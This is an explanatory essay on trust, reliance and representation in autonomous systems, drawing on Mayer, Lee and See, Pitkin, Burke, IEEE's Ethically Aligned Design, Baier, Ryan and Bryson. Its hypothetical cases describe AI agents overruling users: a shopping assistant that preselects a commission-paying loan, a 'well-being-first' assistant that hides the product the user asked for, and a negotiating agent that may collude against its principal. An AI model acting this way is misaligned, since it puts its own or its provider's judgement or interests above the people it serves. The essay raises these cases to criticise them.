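# Trust in Autonomous Systems and Machines as Representatives of People

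## What trust, delegation and representation mean

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each step. Researchers who study trust in such systems ask when people will depend on them and when they should. A newer question, with roots in political theory, is whether such a system can represent a person in dealings with other people. Most of the vocabulary for both topics comes from organisational psychology, engineering and political philosophy, and much of it predates these systems.

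A woman who wants to sell her bicycle tells an AI agent to write the advertisement, answer the buyers and agree a price of at least $150. An AI agent is an autonomous system that is built on an AI model and acts through tools, accounts or messages. The woman is the principal, the person on whose behalf a representative acts. The agent is her machine representative because it deals with others in her name. Her instructions are its mandate, which consists of a goal (sell the bicycle), a limit (at least $150) and a power (to close the deal without asking her). The provider, the company that runs the system, may have interests of its own, such as a fee on each sale. The buyers are third parties, people other than the principal and the provider whom the representative affects. They have to decide whether to believe what the agent writes about the bicycle's brakes.

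### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Suppose the seller goes to bed and leaves the AI agent to answer messages overnight. She is relying on it, much as she relies on the bicycle's lock, because she acts on the expectation that it will work, whatever she thinks of its motives. Trust involves more than reliance. It is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party in the expectation that it will act well towards you. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities in that party that make trust justified, whether or not anyone trusts it. The three need not occur together. She may trust a system that does not deserve it, or rely on one she distrusts, because she has no time to sell the bicycle herself.

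The definition of trust derives from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a starting point for both management scholars and engineers. The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, on the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The last clause separates trust from control. If the seller's software blocks any sale below $150, she is not trusting the AI agent to respect her minimum, because the agent cannot sell for less. Mayer and colleagues would call that cooperation without trust, because outside controls have removed the vulnerability. She does trust the agent with whatever the block leaves open, such as how hard it bargains above $150 and what it tells the buyers.

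They also distinguished trust from predictability. Their example is a boss who always punishes people who bring him bad news. Employees can predict his reaction, so they will not risk telling him anything. An AI agent that always took the first offer over $150 would also be predictable, but that would not be a reason to trust it.

In the model, trust depends partly on the truster's general propensity to trust, which varies from person to person and matters most before the truster knows anything about the other party. The rest depends on three qualities the truster perceives in the other party.

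Ability is skill within a particular domain. Someone may be good at technical analysis but bad with an important customer, so trust in them should vary with the task. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do the truster good, aside from any profit motive. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor who helps a junior colleague though neither required nor rewarded for it. Integrity means that the party sticks to principles the truster finds acceptable. Consistency is not enough, since few customers would credit a firm with integrity for consistently pursuing profit at all costs.

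Each quality can vary without the others, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. An AI agent might write excellent advertisements (ability) and follow its stated rules (integrity) while the company behind it cares only about how fast listings turn over (a lack of benevolence). Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most at the start of a relationship, when people have only reputation to go on, and benevolence to matter more as they gain direct experience. The article proposed these ideas for others to test and reports no experiment. Its model also concerns two identifiable parties in an organisation, and requires that the trusted party appear to act with volition. It is not obvious that software meets that condition, and some philosophers hold that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

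*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews decades of work on autopilots, process controllers and navigation aids. It begins with examples of two errors, which the field calls misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as operators in some paper mills did with automated controllers.

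Lee and See treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not switch it on, because there is no time or because doing the job by hand is less trouble. The number of people who use a system is therefore poor evidence of how many trust it, which matters for any claim linking trust to wide adoption. Mayer and colleagues instead defined trust as a willingness to act. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, joins the two definitions by treating willingness as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. The seller might think equally well of an AI agent in both cases, but let it sell the bicycle and not her flat.

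Lee and See aimed for appropriate trust, not simply more trust. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the system performs the task. They added two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in performance produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A seller whose trust is highly specific would let the AI agent describe the bicycle, which it does well, but would check its judgement of a suspicious payment herself.

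People need information to calibrate their trust, and Lee and See sorted it into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence. The match between purpose and benevolence is the weakest. Lee and See wrote that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and that people may still attribute motives to it once it starts to talk. For the bicycle seller, then, the question of benevolence is whether the provider built the system to get sellers a good price or to close sales quickly.

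Trust in automation may also form in a different order from trust between people, which often begins with observed reliability and ends in something like faith. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which faith came first, among operators who had read a description of what the automation was for. Anyone who has read only a provider's account of its product is in much the same position, with confidence in its purpose but no record of performance to check that confidence against. Trust that rests on a single basis like this tends to be fragile.

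### From advice to delegation

If the seller had only asked what the bicycle was worth, and the system had answered "$180", she could have compared the figure with similar advertisements, dismissed it or asked again. Advice gives the principal a chance to judge the output before it has consequences. Delegation, which means handing a task to another party together with the authority to carry it out, removes that chance. When the AI agent writes "yes, $160, you can collect it on Saturday", it commits the seller before she has judged the result. She can review the deal afterwards, but by then the buyer has at least a moral claim on her.

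This is why delegation depends so heavily on trust. Mayer and colleagues observed that trust must replace supervision in self-directed work teams because managers can no longer watch everyone directly. A seller who read and approved every message would be supervising again, and would lose most of the reason for delegating.

People delegate to machines somewhat differently than they do to other people. Lee and See describe a study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some knew they were handing it to an automatic controller, while others believed they were handing it to a fellow operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. The decision to delegate followed trust more closely when participants thought the recipient was a machine. When they thought it was a person, those who felt that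 others saw them as less trustworthy were more willing to hand over control. Because the controller was the same, the study isolates the effect of what participants believed. One explanation is that operators share responsibility with a colleague but feel that they keep all of it when they use a machine. However, controlling a pump does not involve bargaining with anyone or an opportunity to mislead them.

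Delegation also raises what economists and political scientists call the principal-agent problem. "Agent" here has its older sense of anyone, human or not, who acts for a principal. The two may have different goals, and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does.

Suppose the provider of an AI selling agent takes 5 per cent of each sale. A buyer offers $180 now and would go to $200 after two days of haggling. Waiting would earn the seller another $19 but the provider only $1, and the provider also has to pay for the computing that the haggling uses. If the provider has tuned the agent for speed, the seller can lose money even if the agent has no desires of its own. The agent has read every message from every buyer and the seller has read none, so she cannot tell from the $180 price whether the market was poor or the agent bargained badly.

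The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes two broad remedies, using the political theorist Jane Mansbridge's terms. In a sanctions model, the principal assumes a conflict of interest, monitors the representative closely, and rewards or punishes it. In a selection model, she looks for a representative that already has its own reasons to do what she wants, so she needs to monitor it less. Mansbridge thinks real arrangements always mix the two. For a machine representative, selection looks attractive because monitoring takes up the time that delegation was meant to save, but the principal has to know something about how the provider built the system and what the provider earns from it. The law also recognizes fiduciary duties, which oblige one party to put another's interests before its own within a relationship of trust. A lawyer or a guardian may owe such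 a duty, but software cannot owe it in the same way because it has no legal personality, so the duty would have to fall on someone behind it.

### Acting for someone else

Delegating a task to a machine does not always make the machine a representative. A person who uses a washing machine has delegated a task, but nobody thinks the machine speaks for her. The bicycle buyers do treat the AI agent's words as the seller's, so different things can go wrong.

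The standard work on representation is *The Concept of Representation* (1967), by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. She starts with the word itself, which means to make present again something that is literally absent, and then distinguishes several senses in which people use it. One is formal, and concerns how a representative gets and keeps the position. It includes authorisation, when the represented give someone the power to act in their name, and accountability, when they can later call that person to answer for what was done. In politics, elections provide both. In the bicycle sale, the mandate is the authorisation, and accountability would be whatever the seller can do on Sunday about a bad deal struck on Saturday.

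Mansbridge distinguishes two senses of accountability, giving an account of one's reasons and facing a penalty. An AI agent can readily give an account, though it may not be accurate. Penalizing the agent is harder. The seller can stop using the system or complain to the company that provides it, but either would affect that company more than the program.

Formal arrangements don't measure how well a representative behaves. An elected member may hold the seat legitimately, face the voters on schedule and still serve them badly. Pitkin therefore gave most weight to a substantive sense of representation, acting for others, in which the representative promotes the interest of the represented while remaining responsive to their wishes. She thought this was inherently paradoxical, since "the represented must be both present and not present". Representatives must do more than transmit messages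 if they are really to act, but they stop representing the principal if they ignore the principal's wishes. Her solution, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the representative need not follow those wishes literally, but they must stay "potentially there and potentially relevant", and the representative must not be in serious and lasting conflict with them.

The best-known dispute in the field is over which side of that paradox should take priority. An instructed delegate carries out the principal's expressed wishes, while a trustee uses judgement about the principal's interests, even against those wishes. (Writers on trust also use "trustee" for any trusted party; here it always means this kind of representative.) Suppose a buyer offers $145 in cash tonight, and the only other enquiry, at $170, looks like a fraud. The delegate refuses the $145 because the seller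 said $150. The trustee may accept it, reasoning that she would surely prefer $145 to nothing. Most people would want the AI agent to wake her up and ask, which is often possible and is the easiest way to resolve the dilemma, but is impractical if it happens forty times a night.

Edmund Burke made the classic case for the representative as trustee in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given on 3 November 1774 to the voters who had just elected him to Parliament. His fellow member had spoken in favour of binding instructions from constituents. Burke granted that voters' wishes should have great weight and that a member should always prefer their interest to his own. But he told them that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment", and that a representative betrays voters if he gives up that judgement to their opinion. His main reason was that government is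 a matter of reason, not will. He argued that it makes no sense for one set of men to deliberate and another to decide, when those who decide are perhaps three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments.

Part of Burke's case carries over well to machines, because the AI agent hears the arguments and an instruction written the day before cannot have taken them into account. But his case also depended on Parliament being one nation's deliberative assembly, "not a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests", and that part does not carry over. On his account, ambassadors maintain their own side's interest against the others. A seller haggling with a buyer is much closer to that congress than to Parliament, so a machine ambassador is the kind of representative his case excluded.

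Borrowing from Burke raises a second difficulty. Pitkin pointed out that Burke thought of interests as objective and detached from particular people. He spoke of the agricultural interest, and hardly ever of what a particular farmer wanted. If interests are like that, an expert can know them better than the people concerned. But the seller's interest in her bicycle depends on her own preferences. She might take $20 less from a student who would ride it, and nobody could work this out from the market price, so a trustee acting for her still has to know what she wants.

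Burke's voters could penalize him for his independence. According to the editor's introduction to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, his votes against their wishes caused so much discontent that he clearly could not win in 1780, and he withdrew and took a safe seat from a patron. A machine representative with a trustee's freedom would need to be subject to some similar penalty.

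In practice, the choice between delegate and trustee is seldom all or nothing. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks the old contrast combines three separate questions: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement it uses, and how far it responds to sanctions. The bicycle agreement could settle each one separately. The AI agent might aim only at the seller's good, use its own judgement on wording and counter-offers, and defer to hers on the minimum price.

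Two questions follow. The first is whether autonomous systems must earn trust by doing good beyond their task for people to use them widely and fruitfully, as the engineering body IEEE has argued, or whether dependable performance is enough. The second is when a person can trust a machine to represent her to people with their own interests, as a state trusts an ambassador.

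## The case that machines must do good beyond their task to be trusted

In 2019, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published *Ethically Aligned Design*, a book on the ethics of autonomous systems. The book opens by saying that these systems should benefit people and the environment "beyond simply reaching functional goals". It argues that people will then trust the technology more, and that without this trust they cannot make "fruitful use" of it in daily life.

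The standards association launched the programme behind the book in April 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Global Initiative Aims to Advance Ethical Design of AI*. Volunteers wrote the book in committees on subjects such as law, well-being and personal data. In a blog post also called *Ethically Aligned Design*, Winfield (2016), a robot ethicist who co-chaired the committee on general principles, welcomed the project because of IEEE's international reach. Most earlier efforts had been national. Just over a hundred people contributed to the first draft, and by 2019 IEEE counted more than a thousand participants, including lawyers, philosophers and officials as well as engineers. IEEE published drafts for comment in December 2016 and December 2017. The first drew over 200 pages of responses and the second over 300, which IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* reproduces as received.

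The committees started from the premise that autonomous systems exist to reduce human intervention in daily life, which raises worries about privacy, discrimination and the loss of skills. They also thought that developers were measuring success too narrowly, by profit, consumption or safety at work. The book is not IEEE policy, and a disclaimer attributes its opinions to the contributors. But the standards association's board endorsed it and offered it to businesses and governments to consider.

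### How the claim changed

The sentence about trust appears in all three versions, with small differences. The 2016 wording comes from the first draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, and the 2017 wording from IEEE's *Executive Summary* of the second draft.

| Version | What it demands | Effect on trust | What needs the trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 draft | Systems "have to behave in a way that is beneficial to people" | "will allow for an elevated level of trust" | "a fruitful pervasive use" |
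| 2017 draft | The same | The same | "fruitful, pervasive use" |
| 2019 first edition | Systems "must be developed and should operate" so as to benefit "people and the environment" | "will foster the heightened level of trust" | "fruitful use" |

The most important change is the loss of the word "pervasive". A claim that pervasive use needs trust is partly about how many people use the systems, so a critic could refute it by finding a system that most people use and few trust. Such a system would not refute the 2019 claim, because its defenders could answer that the use was widespread but not fruitful. The 2019 claim commits them to less and is harder to test, because people disagree about what makes use fruitful.

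Dropping the word also removed a tension in IEEE's 2017 draft, which begins by saying that the use of these systems is becoming pervasive and two sentences later makes trust a condition of pervasive use. If the systems were already spreading before their makers had won that trust, trust could hardly be necessary for them to spread. The 2019 edition still says that their use is becoming pervasive, but it no longer makes trust a condition of pervasive use.

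The stronger claim partly survives elsewhere in the first edition. IEEE warns that harm from autonomous systems can "delay or prevent" their adoption, and that devices built around financial measures might fail in the market. Its example is a companion robot that leaves older people lonelier because the developer rushed it out without considering their needs. The robot is hypothetical, so the example shows how the claim could be true but is not evidence for it.

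Another change is that the first edition requires people to develop the systems beneficially, whereas the drafts required the systems themselves to "behave" that way. This is an improvement, given Lee and See's point that automation embodies its designers' intentions and has none of its own.

### The argument in steps

The 2019 argument needs four premises to reach its conclusion:

1. Autonomous systems yield their full benefit only if people use them fruitfully in daily life.
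2. Fruitful use needs a heightened level of trust.
3. Systems that only do their task do not earn that much trust.
4. Systems that also benefit people and the environment do earn it.
5. Therefore developers should build systems that benefit people beyond the task.

Premise 3, which IEEE's opening paragraph implies but does not state, is the easiest to doubt. Most people who use lifts have never wondered whether the manufacturer wished them well. If a long record of working properly is enough for fruitful use, the conclusion does not follow, at least for simple devices.

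Premise 4 has a different problem because it depends on people noticing the benefit. A system can protect its users in ways they never see, which gives them no reason to trust it more. It can also sound caring while doing nothing for them. IEEE's text makes this easy to miss because it sometimes uses "trust" for what the earlier section called trustworthiness. Under the heading of technical dependability, it explains trust as systems reliably and safely achieving their objectives while advancing human values. That describes the system but not the attitude of its users, who might still be suspicious of a system that fully met the description.

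IEEE also has reasons for its conclusion that don't depend on trust. The first edition names *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for human flourishing, as the ultimate goal, and it treats human rights as binding in themselves. Its contributors would presumably still want beneficial systems even if benefits had no effect on trust. The trust argument adds a reason that might persuade a company that mainly cares whether customers will use its product.

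Engen, Pickering and Walland (2016), researchers in Southampton, made a related claim in the same year as the first draft. They argued in *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks; Impacts and Trust Implications* that trust must develop before people can realise the full potential of future technology. Two of their cases help show when "beyond the task" adds anything. In one, a network of cameras, signs and phones guides a crowd out of a building in an emergency. Its task is to keep people safe, so a system that does this well has already done them good, and premise 3 has little to apply to.

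The other case was a small pilot study of an app that would log the movements of people with chronic conditions such as rheumatoid arthritis and send the results to their clinicians. In interviews, patients were willing to trust the app to collect the data and showed no concern about who would see it. They worried that their clinicians might stop giving them personal care. These patients cared about an effect of the technology outside its function, as IEEE would expect, but they were still willing to trust the app to do its job, which counts against premise 3. A few interviews about willingness to use an app can't settle the matter.

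### Three readings of "needed"

IEEE's claim that fruitful use needs trust could mean that people will not use systems they do not trust. This causal reading fits the 2016 wording best. To test it, a researcher would have to measure trust before people decide whether to use a system, make sure they are free to refuse, and hold price and convenience equal. Counting users is not enough, because an office worker whose employer requires a system may use it without trusting it.

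On the quality reading, people may use a system without trusting it, but they will use it badly. They might check every result by hand, ignore good advice or hold back information the system needs. To test this, researchers would compare people who use the same system but trust it to different degrees. They would need to measure fruitful use independently of trust, such as by errors avoided or money saved, or the claim would be true by definition. The claim also needs amending, because higher trust in a poor system makes its use less fruitful. The quality reading therefore supports calibrated trust, and the first edition's "heightened level" is the wrong target unless the systems deserve it. Later sections discuss the evidence on both readings.

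The normative reading is that it is wrong to make people depend on a system that has not earned their trust, even if they use it willingly and often. This claim rests on a moral argument about what we owe to people who are vulnerable to us, so no survey could establish or refute it. Facts still matter in particular cases, such as whether users could have refused the system and whether they knew whose interests it served. Much of the 2019 edition is also normative. IEEE calls its principles "imperatives", and developers would have to follow its principle on human rights even if violating those rights increased sales.

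Refuting the causal reading does not refute IEEE's whole case, because the moral reading could still hold. Someone could accept that nearly everybody will use untrustworthy systems and conclude that this makes the makers' moral duty more urgent.

### What "beneficial" adds to doing the job

The committees' list of general principles grew from four in 2016 to five in 2017 and eight in 2019. Well-being became a separate principle in the second draft. The final eight are human rights, well-being, data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse and competence. Effectiveness and competence are largely about doing the task properly. Under effectiveness, IEEE states that people will not trust systems unless someone can show that they work, so the book also includes much of the rival view that performance earns trust.

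An example helps explain the other principles. Suppose a man asks a shopping assistant for a washing machine that fits a narrow gap in his kitchen. Within ten seconds it finds a good one for $600. It displays the price as $34 a month, with a two-year loan at 30 per cent a year already selected, and he taps "buy". He will pay about $805 in total, and the lender pays the assistant's provider a commission. The assistant later sells him a phone and a sofa in the same way, and by spring he cannot keep up with the payments.

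The assistant did its task well, since the search was quick and the machine fits, and it may have broken no law. IEEE observes that such a system can be legal, profitable and safe to use without contributing anything to well-being. It proposes making increased well-being "a primary success criterion". The provider would then have to track its customers' debts and stress alongside its sales, and count this customer's case as a failure.

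Data agency is relevant to how the assistant chose its pitch. It may have used bank records showing that he runs short of money before payday. He would have agreed to this somewhere in the terms and conditions, but IEEE calls current digital consent a "misnomer", because most people click through long, unreadable terms to get the service. The book instead proposes a personal software agent that would answer data requests on his behalf, an idea that belongs with the case for machine ambassadors.

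Transparency means that someone can always discover why a system made a decision. For robots in the home, IEEE suggests a "why-did-you-do-that button". Such a button on the shopping assistant would show that it selected the loan because the lender pays commission. Accountability requires a record of who is legally responsible for the system and of its main parameters, including the goals its makers optimised it for. An investigator could then learn whether the provider had trained the assistant to maximise commission.

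This customer trusted the assistant and used it often, but the use was not fruitful because the assistant did not deserve his trust. If he had trusted it more, he would have gone further into debt. The example therefore supports IEEE's demand for beneficial systems, but it casts some doubt on the idea that the demand matters because meeting it raises trust.

### Who decides what is good for the buyer

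Suppose the provider accepts the criticism and rebuilds the assistant to put well-being first. The man already has two loans, so the assistant hides the $600 machine and shows him a used one for $200. He might be grateful, but he might also have a new baby and a better-paid job starting in May, and have sensibly decided to borrow. He asked for a washing machine, and the assistant overruled him about how to spend his own money.

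One objection to requiring machines to do good beyond their task is that it could lead to paternalism, the overriding of people's choices for their own good. Such a machine needs a standard of what is good, and in practice its provider will set that standard. Requiring benevolence could therefore give companies more power over their customers than requiring only competence would.

IEEE's committees anticipated part of this. IEEE declines to endorse any single measure of well-being. It asks developers to choose measures together with the people their system affects, keep monitoring the effects, and be ready to withdraw a technology that reduces well-being as those people define it. No gain in well-being can justify violating human rights, since a government could otherwise cite its nation's culture or stability to justify persecution. These rules stop a provider from imposing its own idea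 of the good life on everyone, but they give less protection to an individual who disagrees with the group. Shoppers as a whole may well agree that less debt is better, but this shopper still wants the loan. The difficulty resembles the one Pitkin found in Burke, who thought of interests as detached from the particular people who have them.

The book's better answer is its rule on nudges, which are small changes in how a system presents choices that alter what people do. IEEE wants nudging, whether commercial or well-meant, only where the user has opted in, with a record of who is nudging and access to the facts behind it. Neither the preselected loan nor the hidden washing machine would be allowed without the man's agreement. But this rule depends on meaningful consent, and the same book argues that most online consent is not meaningful. If he agrees to "helpful suggestions" by ticking a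 box on page nine, the rule protects him very little.

IEEE also concedes much of the objection by making an exception. In its chapter on affective computing, which covers systems that detect or express emotion, it accepts that deception may be permissible "for the benefit of the person being deceived", as in search and rescue or the care of children or older people. The designer must justify the deception, and an outside body should certify the reasoning. Still, the deceived person has not consented, and it is hard to see how the basis of the decision can "always be discoverable" while the deception lasts. The exception could also damage trust, because a woman who knows that her care robot may lie to her for her own good has a reason to doubt it whenever it reassures her.

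A more modest demand would avoid most of these problems. The assistant could show the $805 next to the $600, leave the loan unselected, disclose the commission and ask whether he wants to see cheaper machines. That would serve his interests as he understands them without needing a theory of his well-being. It falls short of making well-being a primary measure of success, but it would have prevented the harm in the original example.

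Doing good for the user can also harm other people. An assistant that buys twenty tins of scarce baby formula the moment a shop restocks serves its user well but leaves none for other parents. IEEE says these technologies should serve all people, not just small groups, and that the people a system affects unintentionally should also have a say in how developers measure its success. That would include the other parents, but the developer would still have to decide how many tins the assistant may buy. IEEE's 2016 draft had already listed "moral overload", the conflict between the many norms that apply to one system, among the issues its committees had to address.

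### Standards and certification

The man with the washing machine cannot inspect what the provider trained its assistant to do, so someone else would have to check for him. IEEE usually handles this through technical standards, and its committees began turning the principles into standards while still drafting them. There were three projects in 2016, eleven in 2017 and fourteen in 2019, numbered from P7000 to P7013. IEEE described them as its standards association's first series to focus explicitly on societal and ethical issues. P7000 sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design. P7001 covers transparency, P7008 nudging and P7010 measures of well-being. Together, these standards address most of what went wrong with the shopping assistant.

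IEEE also set up a certification programme to award marks to companies' products and services. The European Commission's expert group on AI named *Ethically Aligned Design* as a major source for its draft guidelines. In 2019 IEEE was still developing the fourteen standards and working out the certification programme's procedures. Companies could adopt as much or as little of the book as they liked.

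The planned marks covered transparency, accountability and the reduction of algorithmic bias, which are easier for an outside assessor to check than well-being. A shopping assistant might earn all three marks by disclosing its commission, naming the company responsible and treating every group of customers alike, even if it made its money from customers' debts.

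## The case for relying on machines without trusting them

Some philosophers and computer scientists think nobody should trust a machine, however well it works, because trust is the wrong attitude to take to a thing. They want people to rely on machines, as people already rely on lifts, and to trust only the people and institutions behind them. IEEE's committees, by contrast, assumed that people ought to trust a good autonomous system.

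### Betrayal and disappointment

The moral philosopher Annette Baier drew the distinction between relying and trusting behind this view in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but they could not have accused him of betraying them, because they had been counting on his habits and not on his good will.

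For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their good will towards you, which leaves you open to harm if they lose it. People often depend on each other without depending on good will. After someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers may still have to shop there. They may count on new security guards to deter poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, without trusting anyone. They may also trust the shopkeeper, if they think he wants them unharmed, at least when keeping them safe doesn't cost him money.

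Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies the distinction to AI. He criticises the European Commission's expert group, which in its 2019 guidelines asked people to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations that build and use it. He compares the guidelines with three accounts of trust. On the rational account, you trust someone when you predict that they will do what you are counting on, whatever their reasons. Baier's affective account requires good will. On the normative account, you expect people to do what they ought to do, and you may blame them if they don't.

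AI systems meet the rational account of trust, since people can have confidence in them, find them competent and be vulnerable to what they do. But Ryan denies that predicting how something will behave amounts to trusting it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict that he will behave properly, but they have no reason to trust him. People can also trust someone with a poor record, as when they make peace with an enemy who has broken agreements before.

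Ryan argues that AI fails the affective account of trust because it feels nothing towards the person it helps, even if engineers program it to respond as a caring person would. In Ryan's view, it also fails the normative account because it cannot bear responsibility for what it does. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* likewise concludes that medical AI can be reliable but not trustworthy.

Tavani, however, holds in *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics* that people can have trust relationships with artificial systems, at several levels. He imagines having a robot chauffeur that won't drive through a red light even though his wife urgently needs to get to hospital. He would feel let down, but as Ryan points out, even Tavani thinks it would be unfair to say the robot had betrayed him, because its programming left it no alternative.

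Ryan's argument about responsibility is stronger than his argument about feelings, because it is hard to tell from the outside what, if anything, a system feels, and trust may not require good will anyway. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, reports the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor purely for her professionalism. But the doctor can answer for a mistake and lose her licence over it. Ryan also limited his case to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. An AI agent that writes letters and negotiates prices is less narrow than the systems he had in mind, but having more skills does not make it a sensible thing to blame.

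### Who answers for the damage

Bryson (2018), a computer scientist, gives two reasons in *AI & Global Governance* why no one should trust AI. The weaker one is that trust, as she defines it, is a relationship between peers, and only other software could be AI's peer. But a small child trusts its parents without being their peer. Her better reason is that nobody should need to trust AI, since engineers can build it so that people can find out what went wrong and who was responsible. She also writes in *Posts in 2018*, the list of publications on her website, that we don't need trust if we know for certain who is at fault.

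Talk of trusting AI can shift responsibility away from its makers. Bryson expects dishonest companies to blame their software's autonomy or consciousness for the damage it does. She warns that an AI system treated as a person by law would be "the ultimate shell company". A company could pass its obligations to the system, and courts could not deter the system because it does not suffer as people do when they lose money or liberty.

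One objection to holding makers responsible is that they cannot control a system that learns. Ryan discusses a version from Andreas Matthias, who argued that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for actions that nobody had enough control over. Ryan replies that a car manufacturer could not escape responsibility for a crash by saying that the car had made its own decision. If responsibility makes companies slower to release products, he thinks the delay is worthwhile. Bryson adds that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, although the people in them also learn, and their brains are far harder to inspect than software.

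Bryson argues that developers should record who wrote which code, when and why, test the system before release, and monitor it while people use it. If the system causes harm, the developer should be liable unless it can prove that it did all this. She offers driverless cars as a model, writing in 2018 that after every death caused by one, the world had learned within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did.

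On this view, when people say they trust a machine, they are really trusting its makers. Carli and Najjar (2021), in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, call this "translated trust". Ryan gives the example of eBay, where buyers rely on the website to work and on its algorithms to suggest products, but trust the company to protect them from fraud.

However, good makers do not guarantee a good machine. Nguyen points out that a climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know what that rope has been through, and she can't learn that from the manufacturer's intentions. Makers also cannot fully understand or control some learning algorithms. Middleton, Letouzé and colleagues (2022) see a similar limit to trust in institutions. They write that people have ultimately trusted regulators and standards bodies since the Industrial Revolution, but an AI system that adapts to its users can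 drift from the behaviour it had when it left the factory. Someone therefore has to examine the machine as well as its maker, but it doesn't follow that the machine could pay compensation in the maker's place.

### Can people help trusting machines?

Another reply to Ryan and Bryson is that people will trust machines whatever philosophers advise. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, holds that trust can grow out of social relations without anyone deciding to give it. He accepts that robots don't meet the usual conditions for trust, but argues, in a passage Ryan quotes, that they can support a "virtual trust" because they appear to us somewhat like other people. Ryan calls this trust misplaced and says it leaves people with false beliefs about what the machine can do and obscures who is responsible for it.

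They partly answer different questions, since describing how trust arises does not imply that the machine deserves it. Carli and Najjar accept the case against trusting robots, but think people cannot help attributing human qualities to things they deal with repeatedly. They therefore ask how much trust a robot needs to do its job, and for what purpose, and think designers should aim for the minimum. This conflicts with an approach they call "no trust-no use", which tries to increase trust so that people will accept robots. They describe robots that researchers have given an audible inner voice, so each seems to talk itself through a problem. Users find such a robot more competent and trustworthy. If it solves no more problems than before, the voice has increased their trust without giving them a better reason for it.

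Nguyen defends trust in objects on other grounds. In his sense, you trust something when you rely on it without questioning whether it will work. A novice climber halfway up a wall is relying on her rope, but she keeps wondering whether it will hold. In one training method, she jumps off again and again until falling bores her. By then she trusts the rope and can think about the climb. She also tends to brush off passing doubts about it, although strong evidence, such as a visible cut, would make her question it again.

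This account can explain why people sometimes feel betrayed by things. When a bookshelf collapses, Nguyen is only annoyed, but when a phone or his own memory starts to fail, he reacts more sharply, because he had made it part of how he thinks and acts. He does not claim that a phone deserves moral criticism, and he means his account to supplement theories of trust between people. So he can agree with Ryan that a machine is not morally responsible.

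But if Nguyen is right, Bryson's advice is hard to follow literally. Nobody has time to question everything, so people who delegate have to stop questioning some things, and it would help them more to know which. They might safely stop checking that an AI agent put an appointment on the right day, but keep checking what it agrees to pay.

O'Neill advises aiming for trustworthiness instead of more trust. Ryan quotes her reasoning that trustworthiness is neither necessary nor sufficient for gaining trust, since people often trust deceivers and refuse to trust honest people. This is a reason not to measure success by public trust. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), for instance, argue that ethical governance is essential to building public trust in robots. They may well be right, but such governance would be worth having even if the public remained suspicious. Carli and Najjar treat trustworthiness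 as a property that engineers can build into a robot and measure, whereas Ryan would reserve the word for the organisations and the people in them.

### What is only a dispute about words

That last disagreement is mostly about words. Lee and See's calibrated trust, which matches a system's performance, is close to what Ryan would call well-judged reliance. Bryson's work falls on both sides, since a chapter by Wilson, Rauwolf and Bryson discusses how transparency can help people calibrate their trust in AI. Ryan recommends replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", but a company could change the label without changing its tests or its product.

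The choice between trusting a machine and only relying on it matters more when it affects what people do after something goes wrong. Suppose an AI agent books a caterer for the wrong weekend, which costs a couple their $2,000 deposit, and then says it is terribly sorry for letting them down. The couple may forgive it and not pursue the money if they react as they would to a friend, but if they think of it as a product that failed, they will ask the provider to cover the loss. The attitude also affects design, because a company that wants customers only to rely on its product has less reason to make it sound remorseful.

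### Bridges and negotiators

A driver who crosses a bridge needs to know only whether it will hold. It is harder to see how anyone could rely on a machine negotiator without some belief about its loyalties, because it could collude with the other party.

Suppose a nurse moving to a new city tells an AI agent to find her a quiet flat that isn't too expensive and to settle the terms with the landlord. The agent signs a lease at $1,400 a month. The landlord would have accepted $1,300, but the nurse never learns this. Her instructions left the agent to decide what "quiet" meant, how long to haggle and whether to mention her salary.

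Baier thought that trusting someone with a thing you value usually gives them this kind of discretion. She also saw that good will does not ensure they will use that discretion well. Her example is a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He means well, but he has taken on more than the parents entrusted to him. The nurse could prevent that kind of mistake with a clearer mandate. The missing $100 is a different problem, because it may have gone to someone else on purpose.

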